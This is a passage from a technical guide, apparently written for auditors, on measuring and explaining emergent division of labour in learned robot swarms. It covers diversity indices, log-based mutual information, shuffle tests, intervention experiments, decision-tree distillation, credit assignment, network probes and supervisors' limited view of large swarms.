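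The grouping depends on how much difference we tolerate. At tolerance h, robots can share a group only if no two of them are more than h apart. Balch calculates the entropy at every tolerance and takes the area under the curve, which is called the Hierarchic Social Entropy (HSE). Li and colleagues used HSE to measure the diversity of their stick-pulling robots' gripping times.

For the robots at 0, 0 and 1, any tolerance below 1 gives a group of two and a group of one, with an entropy of 0.918. At 1 and above, all three are in one group and the entropy is zero. HSE is therefore 0.918. Balch's paper gives 0.811 for a two-to-one split, but that is the value for three to one, so correct software will not match the paper on this case.

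HSE and SND respond differently to team size. When Bettini and colleagues gave every robot its own goal, HSE rose from 1.51 for two robots to 5.21 for eight, while SND fell slightly, from 1.51 to 1.43. When they divided the robots equally between two goals, HSE rose from 1.49 for two robots to 1.91 for eight, while SND fell from 1.49 to 0.81. With two goals, HSE would have stayed constant if robots with the same goal had learned exactly the same behaviour.

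An operator who adds a second robot to every role should expect SND to fall even if all the roles remain. With two roles at distance 1, SND falls from 1 to 0.67 as the team grows from two robots to four. HSE stays at 1, so it is better for checking whether distinct behaviours have disappeared.

Balch compared controllers that always respond to a situation in the same way. For controllers that output probabilities, Bettini and colleagues calculated HSE from Wasserstein distances.

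### What a comparison of controllers misses

Robots with identical weights produce identical outputs from identical inputs, so both measures give zero even if the robots have divided the work completely. The leafcutter robots would score zero with two at the source and two at the cache. This holds even if the robots choose actions at random, because identical inputs give them the same probability of each action.

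In one of Bettini and colleagues' experiments, two identical robots carried a bar with an off-centre weight through a gap. Teams with shared and separate controllers both learned to earn the maximum reward. With the shared controller, each robot used its observations to work out which end of the bar it was carrying and acted accordingly, but that team's SND is zero by definition. The team with separate controllers had a clearly positive SND and lost less reward when the researchers added noise to the observations. Higher SND therefore accompanied greater robustness here, but an auditor could not have used SND to tell whether the two robots acted differently.

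When a shared controller receives a robot's number as an input, SND depends on which number each copy is given. If each saved observation keeps the number of the robot that made it, all the copies give the same output and SND is zero. SND can detect that robot 3 always holds the pressure plate only when each copy uses its own number. Controllers with memory raise the same issue because their output depends on their memory as well as their current observation.

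A high score also does not mean that the differences are useful, as the game of tag showed. For example, two robots that pass obstacles on opposite sides raise the score without dividing any work.

### Labelling tasks in the log

A log gives more direct evidence, but someone has to decide what counts as a task. Biologists who study animal groups have long had to make the same decision. Ramesh and Taborsky (2026), in *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour*, filmed groups of ten cichlid fish that could dig sand out of a shelter or defend it against an egg predator in a clear beaker. They counted a fish as digging when it moved sand with its mouth, and as defending when it bit the beaker.

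Rules for logging robots' actions can be concrete. In the leafcutter arena, a robot counts as dropping an item when it releases it on the slope, and as collecting one when it brings it from the cache to the nest. An auditor should prefer such physical events to the software's skill names, which were misleading in the drone volleyball games. Each log entry needs a time, place, robot and, where possible, item.

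A log is less informative when it doesn't identify individuals. Ramesh and Taborsky could tell their fish apart only by size class, and they acknowledge that they may have missed specialists within a class.

Repeated actions are another difficulty, because a robot that drops and picks up the same item five times has not done five useful jobs. Ramesh and Taborsky found that a fish that had just dug or bitten was likely to do so again within about 10 seconds, so they counted repeats within that time as one bout. An auditor can set a time limit for robots in the same way, by plotting how the chance of a repeat falls with time.

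### Counting handovers

The simplest log-based measure is the share of items that more than one robot handled. It suits task partitioning, where one robot's output is the next robot's input. The 92% figure for the best leafcutter controllers comes from this measure.

This share can be high even when no robot has a lasting role. Suppose every item passes through the cache, and a randomly chosen robot does each half of the work. In a team of N robots, two different robots will then handle 1 − 1/N of the items, which is 75% for four robots and 95% for twenty. The leafcutter teams of four exceeded 75%, but repeatedly dropping and picking up items would raise the share expected by chance.

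Some divisions of labour involve no handovers. If one robot guards a door while another patrols the corridor, the share is zero or undefined.

### Mutual information between robots and tasks

A more general measure asks how much better we can guess the task behind a log entry once we know which robot did it. Suppose four robots each perform 20 actions:

| Robot | Drops | Collections |
|---|---|---|
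| 1 | 18 | 2 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 18 |
| 4 | 2 | 18 |

Half of the 80 actions are drops, so before we know the robot, the entropy of the task, H(T), is 1 bit. Once we know the robot, the odds are 90 to 10 and the remaining entropy, H(T|R), is 0.469 bits. The difference, 0.531 bits, is the mutual information between robot and task, I(R;T). Dividing it by the entropy of the tasks gives the index:

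I(R;T)/H(T) = (1 − 0.469)/1 ≈ 0.53

The index is 1 if every robot keeps to one task and zero if all the robots have the same mix.

Published values are not always comparable, because researchers divide by different quantities. Many biologists cite a 2004 paper by Gorelick, Bertram and colleagues for this family of measures. Ramesh and Taborsky also cite it, and divide by the geometric mean of the two entropies, √(H(R) × H(T)). Here H(R) is 2 bits, because the four robots are equally active, so the same log gives 0.38. Dividing by H(R) alone gives 0.27. The wasp study *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists* reports separate indices for how well the individual predicts the task, how well the task predicts the individual, and the overall division of labour.

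For an audit, task entropy is usually the best divisor. With the geometric mean, a perfect split between two tasks scores 0.71 with four robots but 0.5 with sixteen, so a growing swarm would appear to lose its division of labour.

The index also depends on how finely we label the work. If we record each collection as two tasks, lifting an item and delivering it, the index for the same four robots drops from 0.53 to 0.30, because knowing which robot did a task doesn't help us tell lifting from delivering. An auditor should therefore fix the labels before calculating anything and use the same labels for every swarm being compared. It also matters whether the table holds counts or hours, because counts give more weight to short tasks, while hours better show how the robots spend their time.

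The index is undefined if the swarm performs only one task, because H(T) is then zero. In 7 of Ramesh and Taborsky's 33 trials, no fish did either task. They recorded no value for such trials, which is better than recording a zero. Robots that do nothing leave no log entries, so they don't affect the index unless waiting counts as a task.

Neither a high index nor a high SND proves a benefit. According to the title of the wasp study, specialised foragers were less efficient than generalists and died younger.

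### Choosing the time window

Suppose that in the first half of the run, robots 1 and 2 each drop nine items and collect one, while robots 3 and 4 do the reverse. The two pairs then swap roles for the second half. The index is 0.53 in each half, but over the whole run every robot drops ten items and collects ten, so the pooled index is zero.

Gorelick and Bertram (2010), in *Multi-Way Multi-Group Segregation and Diversity Indices*, discuss an equivalent case in employment. In their example, all the men in a university's science department belong to the majority race and all the women to a minority, while the humanities department has the opposite pattern. Sex predicts race perfectly within each department but not at all across the university. They propose calculating indices with and without each variable and averaging the results. The average here is only 0.17, so a swarm that divided its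 work perfectly and then swapped jobs would look weakly organised. An auditor should report each period's values separately.

*Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance*, a study of bee colonies, calculated an index of this type for each day and then pooled the days. With robots, several window lengths are worth trying. If the index stays high as the window grows, each robot is keeping its job. If it falls, the robots are changing jobs, and the window length at which it falls indicates roughly how long they hold them. The index is expected to fall in a swarm like the leafcutter one, where the state of the cache can cause a robot to change jobs.

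The start of a run needs its own window or none at all, because roles may take time to form. Kreider, Janzen and colleagues (2022), in *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour*, used only the last tenth of each simulation for this reason. They simulated groups of identical animals that went foraging when hungry and otherwise looked after the young, and measured how often an animal repeated its previous task:

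D = q/(p₁² + p₂²) − 1

Here q is the proportion of choices that repeat the previous task, and p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of choices that go to each task. The sum p₁² + p₂² is the repetition expected by chance. If both tasks are equally common, D is −1 when animals always alternate, 0 when they choose at random and 1 when they never switch.

Without food sharing, the animals alternated between the tasks and D was −1. When returning foragers split their food equally with others, D rose to about 0.6. Foragers that gave food away soon became hungry and went out again, while those they fed could stay at home.

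D stays high after a job swap. A robot that drops ten items and then collects ten repeats its task in 18 of 19 choices, so D is 0.89. But D is also 0.89 if all four robots drop items in the morning and collect them in the afternoon, although they never divide the work. Kreider and colleagues note that it is hard to capture both consistency within individuals and differences between them with a single measure. Reporting D alongside the mutual-information index covers both. D can't reach 1 when the tasks are not equally common, and with a 90 to 10 split its maximum is 0.22.

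### Comparing with a shuffled log

Short windows produce high scores by accident. If each of four robots appears only once in the log, with two drops and two collections, knowing the robot always tells us the task and the index is 1. To find out what chance alone would produce, an auditor can shuffle the log:

1. Keep every task entry, but deal the robots' names out again at random, so that each robot still has the same number of actions.
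2. Recalculate the index.
3. Repeat this many times, and see where the real value falls among the shuffled ones.

For four robots with equal numbers of drops and collections, the average index after shuffling is as follows.

| Actions per robot | Average index by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.03 |

A value of 0.53 is therefore strong evidence of division when each robot has 20 independent actions, but very weak evidence when each has two. The wasp study included only foragers seen with at least five loads, but according to this table, chance still has a noticeable effect at five actions.

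The same kind of test is common when mutual information is used to measure links between signals. In neuroscience, *A structural and functional subdivision in central orbitofrontal cortex* used 500 shuffles and treated values outside the middle 95% of the shuffled values as significant. *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents* used 100 shuffles and kept only network units that scored more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average. If an auditor tests 20 windows against a 95% range, about one should fall outside it by chance, so a single high window is weak evidence.

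Shuffling individual actions is too lenient a test when actions come in long bouts. Suppose each robot's 20 actions consist of two bouts of ten, and half of all the bouts are dropping. The log then contains only two independent choices per robot. Shuffling whole bouts gives an average index of 0.43, compared with 0.03 for shuffling individual actions, and 77% of the bout shuffles give 0.5 or more.

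Shuffling should also stay within a run, or within a window if the demand for each task changes. Ramesh and Taborsky found that when one fish acted soon after another, it did the same task 82% of the time, which they interpret as copying. But in a trial where the fish only dug, every such pair would match even without copying. Shuffling the times of actions within each trial would show how much of the 82% comes from the mix of tasks in each trial.

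### Finding roles nobody listed

A list of tasks covers only what its author thought of. Clustering the robots' trajectories, meaning their recorded movements and actions over time, can reveal patterns that are missing from the list. A simple version works like this:

1. Cut each robot's record into equal stretches, for example of one minute.
2. Describe each stretch with a few numbers, such as the time spent in each area, the average speed, the time spent carrying something and the distance to the nearest teammate. Put these on a common scale so that no single unit dominates.
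3. Let a clustering algorithm group similar stretches without using the robots' names.
4. Watch recordings from each group and describe what the robots are doing.
5. Use the groups as task labels, and calculate the mutual-information index.

Clustering stretches of behaviour works better than clustering whole robots, because a robot that spends the morning at the source and the afternoon at the cache would look like a generalist when its behaviour is averaged over the day. The last step separates roles from the stages of a single job. If every robot climbs and descends the slope in turn, the algorithm may find a climbing group and a descending group. Over a window that covers several trips, the index would be close to zero, because knowing which robot produced a stretch doesn't help us guess which group the stretch belongs to.

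This method might have identified the hovering attacker in the volleyball games if given a suitable description of each stretch, such as the time since the drone last touched the ball.

Most clustering algorithms return groups even when the data have no natural gaps. Li and colleagues point out that the "right" number of clusters is often not well defined, and used HSE partly to avoid choosing one. An auditor can draw the tree that Balch's method produces, which shows how the groups merge as the tolerance increases. Groups that persist over a wide range of tolerances and reappear in new runs deserve more trust than groups that depend on one setting.

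### Newer proposals

In *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring five kinds of difference between agents: what they observe, how their surroundings affect them, how they affect their surroundings, what earns them reward, and how they choose actions. Their method can work from recorded trajectories when the models are unavailable, which would help an auditor whose supplier won't release the controllers.

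Researchers can measure how much two agents differ by training a neural network to predict an outcome, such as an agent's action, from the agent's situation and identity. The network represents each combination of situation and identity as a probability distribution over a few internal variables. The distance between two agents is the Wasserstein distance between their distributions in the same situation, averaged over many situations. Researchers can also combine several kinds of difference into one distance.

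Hu and colleagues tested this method on four simulated agents in two groups. The overall distance was much smaller within the groups than between them, and the gap widened as they added more kinds of difference. This shows that the method can recover built-in differences, but it is weaker evidence that the method would find roles that formed during training.

Like SND, the method compares agents in the same situation, so identical robots that divide the work by location should still score close to zero. Hu and colleagues also take their data from training, when the controllers are still changing, so an auditor should record new runs with the finished controllers.

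Wang and Lawry's symmetry test complements these measures because it classifies robots by the task rather than by what they learned. If two robots are of the same structural type but their SND is well above zero, the task's structure doesn't require them to differ, and the difference probably arose in training. If they are of different types, some of the difference may reflect their circumstances. Wang and Lawry warn that different behaviour does not establish that robots are of different types.

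### Which measure to use

| Measure | Data needed | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SND | Controllers, and observations from several runs | Average difference between controllers given the same observations | Roles among identical controllers; a lone specialist in a large swarm; whether differences help |
| HSE | Distances between all pairs of controllers | Number, size and separation of groups with similar behaviour | Roles among identical controllers; extra robots added equally to every group |
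| Share of items handled by several robots | Log with item and robot identities | Task partitioning | Work without handovers; which robot does which job; pointless passing |
| Mutual information divided by task entropy | Log with robot and task labels | Robots keeping to different tasks within a window | Job swaps inside the window; idle robots; tasks nobody listed |
| Repetition index D | Order in which each robot does its tasks | Robots staying with a task | Whether the others are doing something different |
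| Trajectory clustering | Positions, actions and sensor readings over time | Patterns of work nobody listed | Anything the chosen descriptions leave out |
| Learned heterogeneity distance | Trajectories with robot identities | Several kinds of difference, even without access to the controllers | Identical robots doing different jobs in different places |

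## Working out what each role does and what it depends on

An index can show that the robots divide the work, but an auditor also needs to know what each role consists of and what would make a robot change roles. Auditors usually start with a description such as "robot 3 is a collector". To be useful, the description has to predict something that is not already in the logs. For example, it might predict that robot 3 will keep collecting after someone carries it to the source, or that another robot will take over if robot 3 breaks down. The auditor can then test the prediction by changing one thing about the swarm.

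### Five tests

A robot's role may depend on its controller's weights, its starting position, its teammates' behaviour, or the state of its surroundings, such as the number of items in a store. These explanations predict different results in a swarm of droppers and collectors.

| Test | Weights | Starting place | Teammates | Store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a dropper and a collector | Each returns to its old job | Each takes over the other's job and keeps it | The pair still covers both jobs, in either order | Each begins with the job nearest to it, then changes as the cache fills or empties |
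| Remove a collector | Nobody replaces it | Nobody replaces it | A dropper replaces it, even if the cache stays at its old level | A dropper replaces it once the cache has filled |
| Add a copy of a collector at the source | It goes down and collects | It stays and drops | It takes the job with too few robots | It takes the job that the cache calls for |
| Fill the cache by hand | No change | No change | No change | Droppers that come down stay to collect |
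| Hide teammates and block messages | No change | No change | Robots crowd into one job or keep switching | No change |

Real roles can depend on several of these at once, so an auditor should expect some mixed results.

Swapping two robots is informative only if they might differ. If they have identical controllers and no memory, the swap changes only their labels, so the jobs must stay where they were. If a supposedly identical robot returns to its old job, it must have taken something with it, such as an identifying number, a stored memory or a faulty sensor. The auditor can swap these one at a time to find out which one is responsible.

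An experiment by Bettini and colleagues shows that a robot's role can depend heavily on its number. Four simulated robots started at a crossroads with food at the end of each corridor. Each robot could sense only whether there was food in the nine grid squares around it, so until one found food, all four had the same observation and a shared controller could only send them the same way. When the controller also received each robot's number, it could learn to send them in different directions, and swapping two robots' numbers should then swap their directions. These teams still did worse than teams held to a high level of diversity.

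A swap during a run can't separate the effect of a robot's starting position from the effect of its current position. To test the effect of starting position, the auditor can start every robot at the same end of the arena and check whether the robots still do both jobs.

Adding a robot changes the crowding as well as the team, so a useful comparison is to add one that drives around without working. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, tested larger teams in a simulated combat game based on StarCraft. Policies trained with three agents a side won about 80% of their games at that size and 22% at nine a side. The larger game was harder, since policies of the same design trained at nine a side won only 11%. An auditor needs a comparison of this kind before blaming the extra robots.

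Changing the number of items in the cache is the most direct test of whether roles respond to it, because it doesn't require modifying the robots. An auditor can add five items, then ten, then twenty, and note when the droppers begin to switch roles. The cache also fills and empties in normal use, so this test is unlikely to put the robots in an unfamiliar situation.

Blocking messages may put a controller in a situation it never met in training. A gentler method is to replace current messages with ones recorded at another time, which look normal but carry no information about the present. If the robots can also see each other, the auditor has to hide what they learn that way too.

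An auditor can also test dependence on teammates by replacing some of them. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025), after four simulated agents had learned together, the researchers replaced two with agents that followed fixed policies. Performance fell drastically. The original agents had relied on simple conventions with each other, and their actions depended little on what they observed or remembered. Such a result shows that the team depends on particular partners, but the auditor still needs the logs to see which jobs went undone.

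### Removing one collector

In the earlier team of two droppers and two collectors, each robot handles two items a minute and the team delivers four. The auditor removes one collector.

If the roles are fixed, the droppers keep releasing four items a minute while the remaining collector delivers two. After an hour, the team has delivered 120 items instead of 240, and the cache has grown by another 120.

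If the roles respond to the cache, the cache begins to fill in the same way, but the next dropper to come down finds plenty of items and stays to collect them. With one dropper and two collectors, the team delivers four items a minute while only two reach the cache, so the cache shrinks until a collector finds nothing and climbs the slope. The team keeps switching between the two arrangements. If it spends half its time in each, it delivers three items a minute, or 180 in the hour, and the cache rises and falls without growing steadily.

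The log of which robot carried each item is better evidence of whether roles are fixed than the number of deliveries alone. The remaining collector spends less time searching when the cache is full, so even a team with fixed roles could deliver more than 120 items.

The trial also has to be long enough. Ferrante's robots took 500 to 1,000 seconds to settle into their first split, so a five-minute trial might end before any dropper had come down. Those robots also change jobs from time to time anyway, so a single switch after the removal is weak evidence that the removal caused it. In simulation, the auditor can save the state of the swarm just before the removal, run it forward many times with and without the collector, and compare how often a dropper switches jobs. With real robots, the comparison runs should include lifting the collector out and putting it straight back, in case the handling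 disturbs the others.

If no dropper takes over, the roles may depend on weights or starting places, and a swap can help show which. If one does take over, it may be responding to the full cache or to the missing teammate. To find out which, the auditor can repeat the removal while taking surplus items out of the cache by hand. If a dropper still takes over, the cache level can't be the reason.

### Giving one robot's observation to another's controller

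The substitution test compares controllers without moving any robots. It works like this:

1. Save what a robot observes at a moment that seems typical of its role, such as a goalkeeper waiting in front of its goal.
2. Give that observation to each teammate's controller and calculate the action it would choose, without carrying it out.
3. Compare those actions with the robot's own.
4. Repeat the test at many other moments, and give the teammates' observations to the robot's controller as well.

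If the teammates' controllers would also keep the goalkeeper in front of the goal, the role comes from the situation. If they would send it towards the ball, the role comes at least partly from the goalkeeper's own controller. Bettini and colleagues traced the goalkeeper's role to its controller by drawing these alternative actions as arrows on pictures of their soccer matches and colouring each player by its average distance from its teammates. The arrows also show how two controllers differ, which SND does not.

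Like SND, the test can't detect roles among identical controllers. It also compares single decisions, each covering a tenth of a second in this soccer game, so two controllers could disagree at one moment and still do the same job. To check, the auditor can install the goalkeeper's controller in another player for whole matches and see whether that player keeps goal.

### Summaries and answers to questions

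With a large team, it may be hard to know which roles to test. Summaries of what the robots do can suggest some. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, produce a summary in four steps:

1. The user lists true-or-false features, such as "robot 2 has detected the victim".
2. A program runs the trained team, describes each moment by these features, and counts how often each combination leads to each other one.
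3. The program finds the most probable route from the start of the mission to the end.
4. It draws a chart of which robots complete which tasks, and in what order.

In one example, a flying robot and two ground robots carry out a rescue. The program found 63 combinations of features and 577 transitions between them, and reduced these to a chart with three columns. In the chart, the flying robot and a ground robot rescue the victim, then both ground robots clear an obstacle, and finally the flying robot fights a fire.

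Even the most probable route may be uncommon. If a route has ten steps and the team takes each with probability 0.8, the team follows the whole route in only about 11% of runs.

The program also answers questions about when robots do something, why they don't, and what they do in given conditions. To explain why two robots are not clearing the obstacle, it compares their situation with those in which they do clear it, and finds the shortest logical statement that distinguishes their situation from the others. The answer might be that neither robot has detected the obstacle. According to *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), such answers describe likely paths rather than a particular run. An operator who asks why robot 3 stopped at 10:15 would learn only what usually goes with stopping.

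Boggess and colleagues tested the method on 116 people. Participants answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with animations of the same behaviour. They got 5.2 out of 6 right with the written answers and 2.3 with answers from an adapted single-robot method, which often left out the need for robots to cooperate.

That version treats the team as if it had one joint policy. When robots act independently, summarising each one separately can be misleading. Suppose two robots share three jobs and never do the same one at the same time. Each collects in 40% of runs, drops in 30% and patrols in 30%. Summarising each robot by its most common job would list both as collectors, even though they never collect at the same time.

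Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, draw one diagram for the whole team in each run. Each point is a task, labelled with the robots that completed it. Arrows connect tasks whose order is known because one robot did both, and the diagram leaves the order of other tasks open. Answers to questions keep this uncertainty by stating that "task A must be completed" but "task B may need to be completed".

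In a study of 20 people, participants answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with separate summaries for each robot. In another study of 21 people, participants did significantly better on all three types of question when the answers they were given included the uncertain conditions. Both studies recruited participants through university mailing lists, and their average ages were about 23 and 24. Participants answered survey questions about robots on grid maps, so the results are weak evidence of how well an operator would follow a moving swarm.

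The diagrams are small, but any one of them may not be typical. In the largest rescue scenario, with nine robots and seven tasks, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question contained 153 conditions, all uncertain, so an operator could do little with it.

Even "must" means only that a condition held in the recorded runs. If robots always happened to clear the obstacle before the fire, the program might list clearing it as a requirement for fighting the fire. An auditor can test this by removing the obstacle or the fire and running the team again. The answers also depend on the features the user chose. For the leafcutter robots, a feature list without the number of items in the cache would leave out the main reason they change jobs.

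### Decision trees fitted to a team

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. To fit one to a neural controller, researchers record what the network does in many situations and use an algorithm to find questions that reproduce those actions. They then run the tree, record what the network would have done in the situations that arise, add these examples to the data and fit the tree again.

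Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried this in *MAVIPER* with two simulated defenders that had to cover two targets. Only one target was real, and their opponent did not know which. When the researchers fitted a tree to each defender separately, each tree worked reasonably well alongside a teammate that kept its network, but the two trees coordinated poorly with each other. When they fitted the trees together, the algorithm predicted what the other robot's tree would do and concentrated on situations where a good joint action mattered. Against a range of opponents, defenders with jointly fitted trees succeeded 44 percentage points more often than those with separately fitted trees.

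This may be because both separately fitted trees relied mostly on the position of the real target, while the jointly fitted trees usually relied on one target each. An auditor reading the separately fitted trees would have missed the division of labour.

Joint fitting is slow. In *Making Teams and Influencing Agents*, Chen, Milani and colleagues (2025) instead choose training examples by their importance to the whole team, then fit each tree on its own. This matched the performance of earlier methods in a fraction of the time.

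Both groups wanted trees that could replace the networks, but an auditor needs a tree that is also a reliable guide to the original network. Milani and colleagues judged their trees by how well the team performed, not by how often a tree and its network chose the same action. A tree could therefore do well on that test while doing the job differently from the network, which would make it a poor guide to how the network behaves.

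Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted decision trees to the networks controlling five simulated drones, which exchanged messages while capturing three targets on a grid. The trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. At that rate, they would disagree about four times per drone over a full run of 200 steps, or 21 times across the team. The drone had at least three neighbours within communication range, where coordination is hardest, in 68% of the disagreements. The networks captured all the targets in 48.2% of runs, and the model built from the trees predicted 43.8%.

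Each tree contained about 1,800 questions, far too many to read. Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting branches of 8 to 15 questions that lead to dangerous situations. An auditor could do the same for the branches where a drone changes jobs.

They also checked for roles, counting a team as having them if, at some point in a run, one drone was more than twice as far from a target as another. The tree-based model met this condition in 68.8% of runs, short of the 75% they required. Even reaching 75% would not have shown a division of labour, because uneven spacing at one moment is not a stable pattern of work.

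### How much each robot contributes

Credit assignment measures how much of the team's result is due to each robot. The simplest method is to remove a robot and measure how much the team's output falls. In the team with two fixed droppers and two fixed collectors, removing any robot cuts deliveries from four items a minute to two, so each appears to contribute two. The four contributions add up to eight, twice the team's output, because a dropper and a collector both get full credit for the same item.

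Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this. The auditor imagines adding the robots one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each robot raises the output when it joins:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of robots, S runs over every group that does not include robot i, |S| is the size of that group, and v is a group's output. Each robot in the team of four gets a value of 1, and the values add up to the four items delivered.

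The removal test and the Shapley value differ more when there is a spare robot. With a third collector, the team still delivers four items a minute, and removing any one collector doesn't lower that rate. The removal test therefore gives each collector a value of zero, although the team would deliver nothing if it had no collectors. Their Shapley values are about 0.47 each, compared with 1.3 for each dropper.

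Boggess and colleagues list several studies that calculate each member's contribution to a learned team, including one by Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2022) that uses Shapley values. The number of possible groups of robots doubles with each extra robot, from 16 for four robots to more than a million for twenty, so the values for large swarms have to be estimated from a sample of the orders in which robots could join the team.

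Neither method identifies roles. In the balanced team, droppers and collectors have the same value despite doing opposite jobs. The values also change if the robots can replace each other. When roles respond to the cache, removing a collector reduces the team's output by one item a minute instead of two, because a dropper partly takes over its work. Credit scores are therefore better for finding robots the team can spare than for finding out what each robot does.

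### Looking inside the network

A robot's role may also be detectable in its controller's internal activity. To check, an auditor can record this activity while the robots work and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from it whether a robot is dropping or collecting. If the probe is accurate on new runs, the activity contains information about the role.

However, the robot may not use the information the probe detects when choosing its job. The probe could be detecting only the robot's position, which would be enough to predict its job because droppers work at the top of the slope and collectors at the bottom. A stronger test is to alter the activity that the probe relies on and see whether the robot changes jobs.

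Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, studied trained agents in 37 simulated scenarios, using measures of mutual information between what the agents had observed, what they remembered and what they did. Every learned policy depended on the past to some extent, but agents needed memory for high reward in only 43% of scenarios. An agent whose behaviour depends on the past may therefore not need memory to perform well, and the dependence is only weak evidence that it does.

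Tessera and colleagues use one measure of how much an agent's action reveals about a teammate's action at the same moment, beyond what both agents observe. They note that it can't distinguish fixed roles from agents adapting to each other. It can also miss fixed roles altogether. If robot 1 always drops and robot 2 always collects, each action is already certain, so the other robot's action adds no information. Another measure, of influence over time, is how much one agent's past helps to predict another's next action. Among three tasks they compare closely, this measure was highest when a stationary agent had to guide a moving one by sending messages.

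Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *ROMA*, built roles into the network. One part turns an agent's current observation into a role code, and another turns that code into a policy. Two extra training terms encourage distinct roles, so the roles count as "pushed" under the grades used for the soccer teams. In a StarCraft battle, the codes grouped the agents by position at the first step, by remaining health at step 8, and by both at step 19. Healthier agents moved forward to protect injured ones. An auditor who labelled the groups "left" and "right" at the first step would have needed new labels by step 8.

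Other researchers examine attention, the weights that some networks give to different parts of their input. Hong labelled the agents in the combat game as Strike, Vanguard or Support, and predicted from these roles that Strike agents would give more weight to Support agents than to Vanguard agents. Three training runs suggested the opposite, but with five runs, four agreed with the prediction. The average weights were 0.53 for Support and 0.47 for Vanguard, a gap smaller than the variation between runs. When Hong removed one kind of layer, Strike agents gave Vanguard agents a weight of 0.75, so the pattern depended on the design of the network as well as on the roles.

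To check whether the weights mattered, Hong blanked out each teammate's data in turn and measured how much the agent's choices changed. The relative sizes of these changes had a correlation of 0.98 with the attention weights. This is better evidence than the weights alone because it shows that the agent's choices depended on the data.

The sparse autoencoder, a newer tool, breaks a network's activity into features that people can often recognise. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to language-model agents trained on the negotiation game Diplomacy, a setting quite different from robots sharing a workspace.

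### When a description is accurate but misleading

A complete account of one robot can leave out what the swarm does. For example, the leafcutter rules contain nothing about the team's even split. An auditor can check a description by simulating a whole team that follows it. If the description is "collect when there are items in the cache, otherwise climb", the simulated team should reproduce the real swarm's split, its deliveries and its response to losing a collector. If the simulated team fails to reproduce any of these, the description is missing something, even if it predicts most of a single robot's actions.

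An observer may also see a plausible role where none exists. A robot that stays near a door could be guarding it, or it could be idle and have stopped there by chance. Watching more of the same footage may not help, but a guarding robot would probably respond differently from an idle one if an intruder approached or someone opened a second door. It also helps to have two people label recordings separately, without seeing robot numbers, before they discuss what the roles might be.

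Interventions can also mislead by putting robots in situations they never meet in use. Some controllers need data about a fixed number of teammates, so when one is missing, the auditor has to fill its place in the input. Hong tested several fillers with a simple network. Its average win rate ranged from 41% to 57% depending on the filler, though results varied widely between training runs. A network designed to ignore empty places was almost unaffected. An apparent change of role after a removal could therefore come from the filler rather than the robot's absence.

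One safeguard is to compare the robots' observations after an intervention with those recorded in normal use. If they are very different, the result is weak evidence of how the swarm normally works. Results can also depend on starting positions. Farooq and Iqbal tested drones that started at random places and warn that their results don't cover clustered starts, so an operator who launches all the drones from one pad would need to repeat the analysis.

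An auditor can also use ordinary events as tests, without interfering with the swarm. When a collector leaves to recharge, the auditor can see whether a dropper takes over. But robots may leave mainly after busy periods, when their batteries are low and the cache is unusually full. The fair comparison is therefore with times when the cache was equally full and no robot left.

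## What human supervisors can see and understand

A supervisor watching a swarm at work has to notice when the division of labour changes in a way that matters, and know what to do about it. The supervisor has only a screen, often just a few seconds, and usually other duties, whereas an analyst with logs can replay a run or rerun the swarm in simulation without one of its robots.

### Too many robots to watch

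A supervisor would probably struggle to follow a large swarm on the obvious display, a map that shows each robot as a moving dot. *The road forward with swarm systems* (Abbass and Mostaghim, 2025), which introduces an issue of *Philosophical Transactions A*, points out that even air traffic controllers can manage only about a dozen aircraft at once, despite long training and strict rules. The map also doesn't show what job each robot is doing, so to notice a change of roles, the supervisor would have to remember what each dot was doing several minutes earlier.

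In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how well people keep track of a swarm whose size changes. Their 34 participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen participants saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, with the number changing by at most two between clips. The other 18 saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16.

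After the swarm shrank slightly, operators' workload was usually the same as or higher than if its size had not changed, as though the effort of watching the larger swarm had not worn off. After the swarm grew slightly, workload was usually the same or lower. These effects faded when the swarm changed by eight drones, but accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

Hunt and colleagues call the results for the smallest changes modest and report no significance tests. They also note that software could detect most missing drones. The result for large increases matters most for a supervisor of emergent roles, because if several robots return from charging together, the supervisor may be tracking the swarm least well just as the robots are taking on new roles.

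### What a summary can hide

Designers often replace the dots that represent individual robots with a summary of the swarm. In a study with 100 participants, *Designing a user-centered interaction interface for human–swarm teaming* found that a heat map was better for usability and acceptance. *A new paradigm for marine ecological monitoring through swarm intelligence* describes an interface that shows performance indicators, alerts and mission progress, and deliberately hides how individual robots coordinate. But Hunt and colleagues note that operators often still need to see individual robots, for example to diagnose a fault.

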